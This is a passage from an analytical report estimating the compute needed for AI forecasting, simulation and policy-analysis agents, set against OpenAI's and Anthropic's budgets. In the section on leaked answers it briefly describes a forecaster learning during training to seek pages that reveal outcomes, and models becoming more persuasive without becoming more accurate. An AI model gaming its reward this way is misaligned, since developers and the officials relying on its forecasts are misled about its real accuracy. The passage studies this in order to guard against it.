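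Measuring this is difficult because history happens only once. The Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which a researcher can save a game, change one thing and play both versions to the end. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tried this on a small scale in June by giving a civilisation 500 gold or switching its government to a republic.

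Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim: Forecasting Simulated Worlds*, reported a much larger study in November. They played eight games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of continuations in which an event happened gave its true probability to within a few percentage points. They gave 24 models a roughly 4,900-token description of each game at turn 60 and asked for the probability of a later event. Then they revealed a fact about the later turns and asked again.

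The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so zero is perfect. Its square root gives the typical size of the error.

| Forecast after the fact is known | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 models | 0.119 | 34 percentage points |
| How often such events happen in other games, without using the fact | 0.064 | 25 percentage points |
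| True probability before the fact, without using the fact | 0.015 | 12 percentage points |

No model did better than the second row. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by too much or too little. On average, the second forecast was no better than the first.

The last row of the table suggests that the models' errors came mostly from a poor understanding of how Freeciv games develop, rather than from poor conditional reasoning. Someone who knew the true odds at turn 60 but ignored the new fact would have had an error of only 12 points, much smaller than the models' error. Even on questions with no conditions, none of the models beat the frequencies from other games when the event's true probability was between 5% and 95%. Nine did on rarer events, but they were the models that gave the lowest forecasts overall,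 which made them less accurate on likelier events.

These results probably understate what a good forecasting system could do, because the models used their lowest reasoning settings, couldn't search, and saw no other games to learn from. A ministry's agents could look up what happened after earlier export controls. But many policies have few close precedents, and for those the agents would be in a similar position to the models in Freeciv.

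The models were better at predicting the effect of a vaccine. Lee and colleagues used the disease simulator Starsim to create four regions with 5,000 people each and told the models how an epidemic had gone over its first 20 days. They then asked how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a simple forecast that left out the vaccine. Their average error score ranged from 0.34 at the highest coverage to 1.08 at the lowest, compared with 2.86 for the simple forecast.

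Policymakers ask this kind of causal question, and the models had clearly learned how vaccines work. But for the same epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that started from the same description. An agent needs only a few thousand tokens to write a program that solves those equations. Where the mechanism is well known, writing such a program is a better use of compute than asking another thousand agents for predictions.

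Tests on real policies are harder to set up. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked models and 12 people to predict how five policy changes would affect activity in the fact-checking system of the Chinese social network Weibo. The correct answers depend on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without each change. The 40 questions cover only five policies, so they provide much less evidence than 40 separate cases would.

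### Simulated populations and wargames

In a simulation, the analyst gives each person or government its own agent and watches what happens, instead of asking an agent what people would do. This could take far more compute than forecasting because the number of agents depends on how many people and governments are simulated rather than on the number of questions.

The 5,000 people in Starsim follow simple programmed rules, so they need no language model. If a language model instead made one 500-token decision a day for each of them, one run of the 40-day forecast would take 100 million tokens. That is under six chip-hours at the average rate of DeepSeek's service. Lee and colleagues ran each scenario 1,000 times, which would take about 5,600 chip-hours with language models. Running all 16 combinations of region and vaccine coverage (including zero coverage) would take 89,000 chip-hours, more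 than six times what Prime Intellect's agents used for 10,000 training runs.

A wargame has fewer players, so it needs much less compute. The 8,000 continuations in the Freeciv study each ran for 150 turns with five civilisations, and the game's own programmed players made all six million moves. Language models using 5,000 tokens per move would have needed 30 billion tokens for the whole study, or about 1,700 chip-hours. At 50,000 tokens per move, they would have needed about 17,000 chip-hours.

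Communication between agents can affect compute needs more than the number of agents does. If 1,000 simulated citizens each write a 100-token message and read 20 messages from others, they read two million tokens per round. If each citizen reads every message, the total is 100 million. Caching would avoid much of that computation when all citizens read the same text in the same order, but not when each reads a different selection.

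Most policy questions don't need 1,000 repetitions. If an event happens in half of all runs, the standard error of its estimated probability is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 5 points with 100. Even the 5-point error is much smaller than the errors in the Freeciv test. Cutting the repetitions to 100 would reduce the epidemic example from 89,000 chip-hours to 8,900.

More repetitions also can't correct a mistake in how the simulated people behave. If real companies would obey the export rule 70% of the time and simulated companies obey it 90% of the time, a million runs will give a very precise estimate based on the wrong compliance rate. Adding simulated people doesn't fix this either when they are all copies of one model with different descriptions, because 5,000 copies could share a habit, such as excessive politeness or caution, that 5,000 real people don't share.

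Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill at forecasting Freeciv's programmed opponents may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. They suggest using social simulators such as Concordia, in which language models play the people, to test whether AI can predict behaviour under social pressure. Success there would mainly show that models can predict other models. Justifying a large simulation for policy purposes would require comparing its results with what real people or governments did, preferably in cases outside the models' training data.

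A simulation can be useful without giving accurate probabilities. If one wargame in 200 ends with a response that nobody in the ministry had considered, an official can judge whether it is plausible. Finding such responses is a good reason to run many games, as long as nobody treats "one in 200" as the real probability.

### Errors that all the copies share

The simulated worlds also reveal mistakes that more agents wouldn't fix. In Micropolis, a city simulator based on *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues asked about rare events with an average probability of 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. In Freeciv, average forecasts were 13% to 34% for events with an average probability of 2%. Combining all the models would therefore still give an answer several times too high, which is a serious problem for a ministry studying an unlikely disaster.

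Models underestimate growth. Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the true value should exceed only 25% of the time. For quantities in the game Freeciv 150 turns ahead, the true value exceeded that number 56% of the time on average.

A stronger model usually reduces shared errors, but not always. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and might suddenly change course. Such patterns are common in finance and epidemics, and arguably in AI itself. Correcting these errors requires comparing forecasts with known outcomes, then recalibrating or training the model better. Neither requires many agents at the time of the forecast.

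### How many agents the ministry needs

The ministry can use these results to revise its study plan. It keeps the 40 outcomes and five options because each raises a separate question. If each condition and outcome depends on up to three conditions, the study needs 2,000 forecasts. Running each forecast ten times costs $160,000. Reviews add 36%, the higher rate from the chart-making test, which brings the total to about $218,000. If each run takes five minutes and reviews add 36% to the time, about 14 agents could finish in a week.

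That is less than 0.5% of the original $49 million, and it buys most of the same information. Even if each condition and outcome depended on six others, the study would cost about $1.7 million and need just over 100 agents.

Within that budget, extra agents are most useful when they do different things. One can read Malaysian customs data while another studies Chinese chip factories, and neither has to wait for the other. Agents can also forecast different outcomes, examine different scenario branches, or look for surprises in different wargames. In principle, a government with thousands of different questions could use thousands of agents at once.

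They are much less useful for the decisions the whole study depends on: which conditions matter, which factors to hold fixed, and which finished reports to believe. A few independent attempts can reveal a disagreement worth investigating. After that, another hundred copies of the same model mostly repeat its mistakes, and the ministry would do better to gather more evidence, try a different model or consult someone who knows the subject.

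## The compute needed to build better forecasting and analysis tools

The $218,000 for the ministry's study pays only for running an existing forecasting agent. Building the agent also takes compute. A developer who only rewrites the prompt needs very little, while one who retrains the model is doing much the same work as any other AI research team.

Testing even a new prompt takes compute. The test set of *Forecast-Dojo* contains 797 event-date pairs, and each model forecast each pair four times. With research tools, GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast, so the full test cost about $18,600. Comparing ten prompts this way would cost almost as much as the ministry's whole study. Such tests can also lead to savings, as when letting GPT-5.5 carry its notes over from one date to the next cut the cost to $3.90 per forecast with no clear change in accuracy.

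### Automated development

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that developing forecasting tools, and others that help people work out what is true, could come to need far more compute than it does now. Two years ago, the main obstacle was that the underlying models were too weak. Existing models are now good enough for many useful tools, but nobody has put in the work to build them.

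As AI agents take over the work of building these tools, a large compute budget can increasingly replace a team of developers. Running the agents and their experiments takes compute, as may training specialised models. Forethought concludes that the best tools may go to "those with deep pockets", and wants AI companies, governments and big philanthropic funders to take an interest early. It gives no figures, but several recent projects show roughly how much compute it takes to train a specialised forecaster.

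### How a model learns to forecast

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used 1,028 past events from *Forecast-Dojo*, all with forecast dates after the model's release in July 2025, so its original training data could not have included the outcomes.

The model gets a question and a past date, and searches a news archive that hides everything published later. It reads articles, does calculations and gives its probabilities. It makes 16 separate attempts at each question and date. Since the outcome is already known, a program can score all the attempts immediately. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers, and the program compares each attempt with the others:

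advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the 16 attempts

Suppose there are two attempts, which give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.04 and −0.36, with an average of −0.20, so their advantages are +0.16 and −0.16. Training makes the searches and reasoning of the first attempt more likely and those of the second less likely. The first attempt may just have been lucky, but over many events, probabilities that match how often things happen get the best rewards.

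One full training run took 136 H200 chips about 62 hours, or about 8,400 chip-hours. That is about 60% of what Prime Intellect's agents used for 10,000 small training runs. At October's hourly price for an H100, the full run would cost about $23,000, though H200s probably cost somewhat more.

Two other projects trained models in a similar way. Mantic did the research for each question in advance and trained the model only to make the prediction. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model do its own searches, as Ye and colleagues did.

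| Project | Model | Past questions | Attempts per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 1,028 events, at 3,965 dates in total | 16 | Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion parameters | About 10,000 | 8 | Metaculus score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 35 billion parameters | 2,113 | 8 | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 |

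These results are on different scales. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so their score runs from 0 to 2. Their trained model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624. Most of the gain from training came from using evidence better. The trained model's forecasts were about 0.06 better than the original model's when both read the same articles, while other models' forecasts improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they read the articles the trained model had found.

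The trained model did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro on past Metaculus questions. Without Mantic's research and prediction tools, training added only three points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Even after training, the model without these tools never reached the score of the untrained model with them. Mantic kept training after the score stopped rising, but the extra training didn't raise it.

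Afifi and colleagues report that their model scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), at about 5% of the cost per forecast. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. The questions were hard, and the models couldn't see market prices, which scored 0.189. The result supports the claim that training makes forecasts cheaper more strongly than the claim that it makes them good.

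Their training run was also much smaller. It involved 16,896 attempts of about 38,000 tokens each, or about 650 million in total. At the average rate of DeepSeek's service, generating the attempts would take 36 chip-hours. Training on them, at three times the compute per token, would take another 108. The real total was probably higher, because chips often sit idle during searches in this kind of training.

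### One improvement can take many training runs

The 8,400 chip-hours cover only the best version of Ye and colleagues' forecaster. The team also trained a version that kept notes between dates, which took 2.3 times as long per step, and a version that saw each event at only one date. They retrained a rival system for comparison.

Four more runs tested a step that many developers use, dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This can make a forecaster overconfident. Suppose the attempts all give about 80%, which is the true probability. Their scores are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the cases where the event happens about four times the weight they should have. The correct odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so training pushes the model from 80% towards 94%.

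In the test, the model trained with this division scored 0.763 and the one trained without it scored 0.673, where lower is better. The model trained with the division did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731, partly because more of its answers were invalid. The two trained models were about equally good at picking the most likely outcome, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

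If the three main versions each trained for the same number of steps, they and the four tests took about 45,000 chip-hours in total, more than five times the published run. This total excludes the rival system and any failed runs. Automated agents could easily try 100 full runs, which would take 840,000 chip-hours and cost about $2.3 million. This supports Forethought's argument that budgets could matter a lot, as long as the extra experiments lead to better forecasters.

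### What people achieve with small budgets

So far, large development budgets haven't been necessary to do well in tournaments. In Metaculus's fall 2025 survey, the time people spent on their bots barely correlated with their scores (r = 0.08). Some of the ten best bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. Hobbyists with no system for training models or testing them on past questions have regularly placed in the top five.

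Much of the useful work in building better tools takes effort but no AI chips. One developer lost 80 points to one mistake with units and about 150 by missing ten questions. Two thirds of the winners checked their bots' output by hand, which is a good way to find such mistakes.

Hobbyists can do this because AI companies have already paid to train the general models they use. Those models also improve quickly. Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a company that trains its own forecaster may have to retrain it fairly soon to stay ahead.

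Even so, the cost per forecast can be small. If a company makes a million forecasts in those six months, a training run of 8,400 chip-hours adds about 30 seconds of chip time to each, or two cents. All 45,000 chip-hours would add about 12 cents. Training can also save money by making a smaller model good enough. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to match the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters matched gpt-oss-120b. If the smaller model saves 23 cents per forecast, as in Afifi and colleagues' comparison with Opus, a $23,000 training run pays for itself after about 100,000 forecasts.

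These gains are mostly on past questions, though, and may not carry over to new ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of questions has not been tested in an expert tournament or with real money.

### More chips can't make events happen sooner

A forecaster needs past events with known outcomes to learn from, and few are suitable. *Forecast-Dojo* started with 13,671 past events for training and kept 1,338. The rest were too short, had too little trading or news coverage, were too predictable, or had articles that might reveal the outcome. The test set shrank from 13,920 events to 230.

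With only 230 test events, there's a limit to how many experiments are useful. The 95% confidence interval for Ye and colleagues' best score runs from 0.574 to 0.677. Much of that uncertainty affects every version equally, but some is specific to each version. If the version-specific part has a standard deviation of just 0.01, the best of 100 equally good versions will appear 0.025 better than average, which is almost a quarter of the gain from training. An agent that tries thousands of versions on the same events would mostly find ones that scored well by chance.

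Developers can get more information from each outcome by forecasting the same event from several dates. Ye and colleagues' score was 0.668 when they used one date per event and 0.626 when they used about four. But forecasts of the same event all depend on one outcome, so four dates provide less information than four events.

Another option is to write more questions from old news reports. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on such questions made a model worse, and that selecting them carefully fixed the problem. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, another system trained on 52,183 of these questions did worse than the untrained model on *Forecast-Dojo*, but better on another benchmark. That system also learned from fixed sets of articles instead of doing its own searches, so the questions may not have been the main reason it did worse.

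In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on questions about events that hadn't happened yet. Each day, a model made four attempts at each of 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The following evening, a program looked up the answers and updated the model. The forecasts generally improved over eight days of training, which used only two A100 chips, an older type than the H100.

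Han and colleagues discarded the attempts on about 36% of the questions because no answer was available in time, and they acknowledge that this wastes compute. Keeping the attempts until the answers arrived would avoid the waste, but a developer would still have to wait ten years for feedback on a question about 2036, however many chips it had.

Simulations partly address this problem. A game like Freeciv can produce as many outcomes as a developer wants, but what a model learns from the game may not apply to export controls.

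### How leaked answers spoil tests

Another problem with past events is that the model may have access to the outcome. Its original training data may include the outcome, or a search may return a page that mentions it. Filtering pages by publication date doesn't fully prevent this, because a website can add the result to an old article and keep the original date.

Even a few leaks can change a ranking. Suppose a forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.200, and leaks let it answer 2% of the questions perfectly. Its score improves to 0.196, a change of twice the gap between Afifi and colleagues' model and Opus.

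Leaks during training are worse. If one of 16 attempts finds a page with the answer, it gets the best reward, and the model learns to search for such pages. Those pages won't exist when the ministry asks about a future event. The compute is wasted, and the developer may not notice, because the score on past questions keeps improving.

Afifi and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by blocking prediction-market sites, removing pages and sentences dated after the forecast, and having Claude Haiku check every remaining result. But a strict filter can also remove good evidence. On a question about whether Trump would meet Iranian diplomats by the end of June 2026, their filter rejected a Wikipedia article about the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and a web page from August 2024. The model ended up reasoning about the 2024 election campaign. It forecast a 20% chance of a meeting, and none took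 place, but this wasn't a very good test of its research.

Forethought suggests training language models only on text from before a certain date. This could take far more compute than any of the projects above. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on H800s, roughly 1,300 times as many as Ye and colleagues' best run. Five such models with different cutoff dates would take about 55 million chip-hours.

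A model trained only on data up to 2015 could make ten-year forecasts that a developer could score today. Such models would also make many more past events usable for training. So the shortage of outcomes keeps compute demand low for developers who use existing models, but it gives a rich developer a reason to spend heavily on training new ones.

### Work that nobody can score

Much policy analysis, such as the ministry's reports on options it never adopted, has no outcome to score. Forethought sees the same difficulty in conceptual research, such as clarifying a confused idea, because people can't easily tell a real clarification from one that is just satisfying. If training rewards analysis that readers find helpful, the model could become more persuasive without being right more often.

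Human experts could judge more of the work, but their time gets relatively more expensive as AI does more of the rest. Forethought suggests looking for ways to make models more accurate by training them against each other, though it doesn't have a method yet.

Without such a method, a sensible developer has little reason to buy much compute for this kind of training. But a government worried about falling behind a rival could still pay for thousands of training runs, see its reports become more convincing, and have no good way to tell whether the advice had improved.

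## Total demand set against the compute of AI developers

A forecast costs a few dollars, the ministry's study about $218,000, and a serious effort to train a better forecaster perhaps a few million. Each is small compared with an AI developer's spending on compute, so the total would be significant only if people wanted many forecasts and studies. This report's own estimate, below, multiplies the prices from earlier sections by four assumed levels of demand and compares the results with what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute.

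### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion in 2026 on computing to develop its models and serve them to users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave the figure in May 2026 while testifying in its court battle with Elon Musk. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 computing bill at $16 billion, about a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

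The $50 billion figure may already be too low. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The long-run compute target OpenAI showed investors also rose by more than 40% between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

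Anthropic's figure is more reliable because it comes from the accounts the company filed before going public. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, converts this to close to $40 billion a year.

About half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says such compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much (a figure assumed for illustration), the $9.9 billion bought as much compute as $7.4 billion would have at long-term prices.

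The shares below are percentages of OpenAI's $50 billion. They are probably too high, because the prices of analysis include the developer's margin, which the $50 billion doesn't. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that half of the API price of OpenAI's models is gross margin. If so, a dollar of analysis takes about 50 cents of compute.

### Four levels of demand

| Assumed demand | Calculation | Cost per year | Share of $50 billion |
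|---|---|---|---|
| One million forecasts | 1,000,000 × $8 | $8 million | 0.016% |
| 10,000 questions, forecast daily | 10,000 × 365 × $8 | $29 million | 0.06% |
| 100,000 questions with 1,024 branches each | 100,000 × 1,024 × $8 | $819 million | 1.6% |
| 10,000 agents working every day | 10,000 × 365 × $300 | $1.1 billion | 2.2% |

OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute, or about $5.7 million an hour. A million forecasts therefore cost the same as 84 minutes of its compute. That would be enough to study 12,500 policies if each needed 80 forecasts, as the export rule with its 40 outcomes did. Forecasting 10,000 questions every day for a year costs the same as five hours of OpenAI's compute.

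The third case costs as much as six days of OpenAI's compute. If each condition and outcome depends on at most three conditions, as in the ministry's revised study, 88 forecasts per question are enough. The cost then falls to $70 million, or 0.14% of the budget.

In the last case, spending is calculated per agent per day instead of per question, so it can also cover reports, wargames and the search for new evidence. The $1.1 billion would pay for about 5,000 studies like the ministry's revised one.

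The $300 figure comes from reports about Apple. Epoch AI describes it as the most that some of the company's software engineers may spend on tokens in a day. Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* (2026) attributes it to Apple's global sourcing teams and calls it an anecdote. Either way, it is one person's allowance for AI use, so it is only a rough guide to what an analysis agent would need.

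Epoch AI calculates that $300 pays for about five million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token and a cache that supplies 80% of the input. An agent that spends this much each day would therefore use 130 million input and output tokens a day. At the average rate of DeepSeek's service, that would take about seven chip-hours, so 10,000 such agents would keep about 3,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If Opus needs five times as much compute per token, the agents would need about 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This share is smaller than the one based on spending.

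### How many agents would use the whole budget

The number of agents that would use up the whole budget is:

agents = annual compute budget ÷ (cost per agent per day × 365)

At $300 a day per agent, $50 billion would pay for about 457,000 agents for a year, more than five times Meta's number of employees. Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate would pay for about 360,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the daily cost, and companies' token budgets vary a lot. SemiAnalysis found budgets from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, someone at another firm says the firm's heaviest users mostly stay under about $1,000 a week.

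All of these are human limits or habits, whereas an agent can work 24 hours a day. At the $26.54 per 45-minute task that Artificial Analysis measured, running Claude Fable 5.2 continuously would cost about $850 a day.

| Basis for the cost of one agent | Cost | 10,000 agents, share of $50 billion | Agents that would use all $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest company budget in SemiAnalysis's range | $250 a month | 0.06% | 17 million |
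| Uber's limit for one tool | $1,500 a month | 0.4% | 2.8 million |
| Heavy users at one firm | $1,000 a week | 1.0% | 960,000 |
| Apple's reported allowance | $300 a day | 2.2% | 457,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 working nonstop | $850 a day | 6.2% | 161,000 |

The last row is probably the best guide to the cost of running agents nonstop on a top model. At that price, 10,000 agents would take up a noticeable but small share of OpenAI's budget.

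### Shares of research compute alone

Forecasts that a ministry buys run on the compute a developer sets aside for customers, and the ministry's payments help fund that compute. But a developer that analyses its own strategy, or donates compute to people studying AI policy, may have to take chips from research. In that case, it is better to compare the demand with the developer's research compute.

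OpenAI has not published its 2026 split between research and inference, so the main assumption here is that the roughly even split of 2025 continues. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI reports $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a research share of about 60%. Inference Magazine's rough guess for a typical laboratory implies 40%. The table applies all three splits to OpenAI's $50 billion.

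| Assumed demand | Research gets 60% ($30 billion) | Research gets 50% ($25 billion) | Research gets 40% ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million forecasts | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 questions, forecast daily | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 100,000 questions, 1,024 branches each | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 agents at $300 a day | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Agents that would use all research compute | 274,000 | 228,000 | 183,000 |

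The split makes hardly any difference in the first two cases. The 10,000 agents would use 4.4% of research compute, which is enough that a head of research would object to losing it. If final training runs still take about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, as they did in 2024, they will cost about $2.4 billion in 2026, and the agents would cost nearly half as much.

Cutting back on analysis would not always free chips for research, though. Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the chips used this way and so may be unable to move them to research. Anthropic pays for this capacity, so its compute bill includes some capacity that its researchers probably could not have used.

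### Which input matters most

The four cases fix inputs that could easily be several times higher or lower. The most important turns out to be the amount of agent work per question, which includes branches, repeated runs and reviews. Here is its effect on the cost of 100,000 questions at $8 per forecast, with reviews adding 36%:

| Work on each question | Equivalent number of forecasts | Total cost | Share of $50 billion |
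|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1 | $0.8 million | 0.002% |
| Ten runs with reviews | 13.6 | $11 million | 0.02% |
| The 88 forecasts that matter, run once | 88 | $70 million | 0.14% |
| The same 88, with ten runs and reviews | 1,197 | $957 million | 1.9% |
| All 1,024 branches, with ten runs and reviews | 13,926 | $11.1 billion | 22% |

The total rises almost 14,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the number of questions stays the same. The study's designer controls most of this increase. The last row costs almost 12 times as much as the one above it, and if the 88 forecasts cover the important dependencies, the extra $10 billion adds very little.

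The price of answering a question at a given quality has a smaller effect. If Murphy's 58-cent forecasts are good enough, every cost in the table falls by a factor of about 14. If each question instead needs a task as large as those in the Fable 5.2 tests, costs rise by a factor of 3.3. The two cases differ by a factor of 46.

The number of decisions could also grow, especially if AI research speeds up. If progress were about ten times as fast, each month would bring roughly a year's worth of choices about new capabilities, safety tests, regulation and exports. The tenfold figure is a supposition, but a large acceleration no longer seems remote. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its share filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

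Twelve times as many decisions would multiply the compute needed in all four cases by 12. The million forecasts would still take only 0.2% of OpenAI's budget, and the 10,000 daily questions would take 0.7%, even with a new forecast every two hours. But the questions with 1,024 branches would take 20%, and the agents 26%. If research gets half the compute, the agents would use more than half of the research budget.

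This probably overstates the increase, because many decisions wouldn't come faster. Elections would still be held on schedule, and building a power station would still take years. If only a fifth of the 100,000 branched questions concern AI and the rest come at their usual pace, demand would rise by a factor of 3.2 instead of 12, and the share would rise to about 5%. Faster AI research should also produce more efficient models, which would reduce the compute each forecast needs.

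Several moderate increases together would raise the total more than any plausible increase in price or the number of decisions alone. In a year with 12 times as many decisions, the careful version of the 100,000 questions, with 88 forecasts each, ten runs and reviews, would cost $11.5 billion, or 23% of the budget, even with no wasteful branches. At 58 cents per forecast, the same work would cost about $830 million, or 1.7%. So if AI progress were very fast, analysis could need a lot of compute or only a little, depending on whether cheap forecasts are good enough.

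### If cheaper analysis leads to more of it

These calculations hold demand fixed while the price changes, but people may ask far more questions when answers cost less. Something similar has happened with AI as a whole. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the cost of compute is falling steeply but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

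Whether it happens with analysis depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If e is constant:

spending = constant × price^(1 − e)

If the price falls by 90% and e is 0.5, people buy 3.2 times as much analysis, and total spending falls by about two thirds. If e is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much, and spending rises by a factor of 3.2. The 10,000 agents would then grow to about 316,000, and their share of OpenAI's budget would rise from 2.2% to 6.9%.

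The same response would hardly matter for the smaller cases. Spending in the million-forecast case would have to rise 125-fold to reach a billion dollars. With an e of 1.5, the price would have to fall by a factor of more than 15,000 for that to happen.

There seem to be no measurements of e for forecasts or policy analysis, and figures for AI in general are hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). So usage grew much faster than prices fell. But Anthropic made some of the price cuts when it introduced new model versions, and customers may have bought more because the models were better.

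Growth over time may be a bigger problem for the low estimates than price cuts. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that token use is growing about tenfold a year. If analysis grows that fast while prices stay the same and developers' budgets triple every year, the million forecasts would take only 0.6% of the budget after three years and about a fifth after six. The 10,000 agents would go from 2.2% to 24% in two years.

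Most analysis probably can't keep growing like that, because people have to read it. A minister who reads ten forecasts a day won't read a thousand, even if each costs only a cent. That limit doesn't apply to forecasts used by software, such as a personal agent that checks the chance of a rail strike before booking a train. Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products. One 58-cent forecast a month for each of them would cost $7 billion a year, or 14% of the budget.

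That would use a lot of compute, but mostly for an ordinary consumer product. It would have little to do with governments planning for advanced AI, and it would need to earn enough to pay for its chips. Demand from policymakers is much more likely to stay near the first two cases, unless they start running large populations of agents.

### If better analysis costs more

Another objection is that $300 a day is the price of an agent at today's quality, and even the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Ten thousand such agents are therefore not a substitute for 10,000 good policy analysts, and the price of that much good analysis is unknown.

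Better analysis will have to come largely from better models, because running today's models more times wouldn't improve it enough. Developers will pay to train better models anyway, for coding and research, so it would be wrong to count the whole training cost as a cost of analysis. The relevant cost is that of running the models.

Ten thousand agents would use a tenth of the $50 billion if each cost $1,370 a day. That is about 4.6 times Apple's reported allowance and 1.6 times the cost of running Fable 5.2 nonstop. A new model could easily cost that much to run at first.

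This cost might soon fall. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was a better model than GPT-4 but cost four to six times less than GPT-4 did at launch. In May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August. Its output tokens cost 7.5 times less than those of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer and stronger model. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys five times as many output tokens from Kimi K2.6 as from Claude Opus 4.7. If Kimi K2.6 were good enough for the 10,000 agents and they used the same number of tokens, they would cost $219 million a year, or 0.4% of OpenAI's budget.

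The price of a fixed level of quality can therefore fall quickly while the best model available stays expensive. A ministry forecasting whether a dam will be finished on time can wait for last year's quality to become cheap, but a government trying to outthink a rival needs the best model now, because the rival will be using it too.

A better model can also reduce the number of forecasts needed. If it used five times as much compute per forecast but could pick out the 88 forecasts that matter, while a weaker model had to work through all 1,024 branches, the better model would use less than half as much compute per question.

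## Whether a small demand still competes when compute is scarce

In the estimates above, analysis takes less than 5% of a developer's research compute, and the simpler kinds take about 0.1% or less. A developer short of chips might still refuse to spare them for analysis.

### What the last chips are worth

Suppose a forecasting team at an AI company asks for 1% of the company's research compute. Leaving the other 99% for research is not enough to justify the request, because 100 teams making the same request would use all the compute. A sensible head of research would rank all proposed projects by expected value per chip-hour and approve them from the top until the chips run out. If the last project approved is a test of a new optimiser, the forecasting team should get its chips only if its work is worth more per chip-hour than that test. The average value of the company's research is irrelevant,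 because it includes projects that nobody would cancel to make room for forecasts.

A small request for compute has an advantage because it displaces only the company's lowest-priority projects, while a request for half the chips would also displace some very good ones. But the company may still refuse a small amount of analysis if it expects the analysis to be worth less than the projects it would displace.

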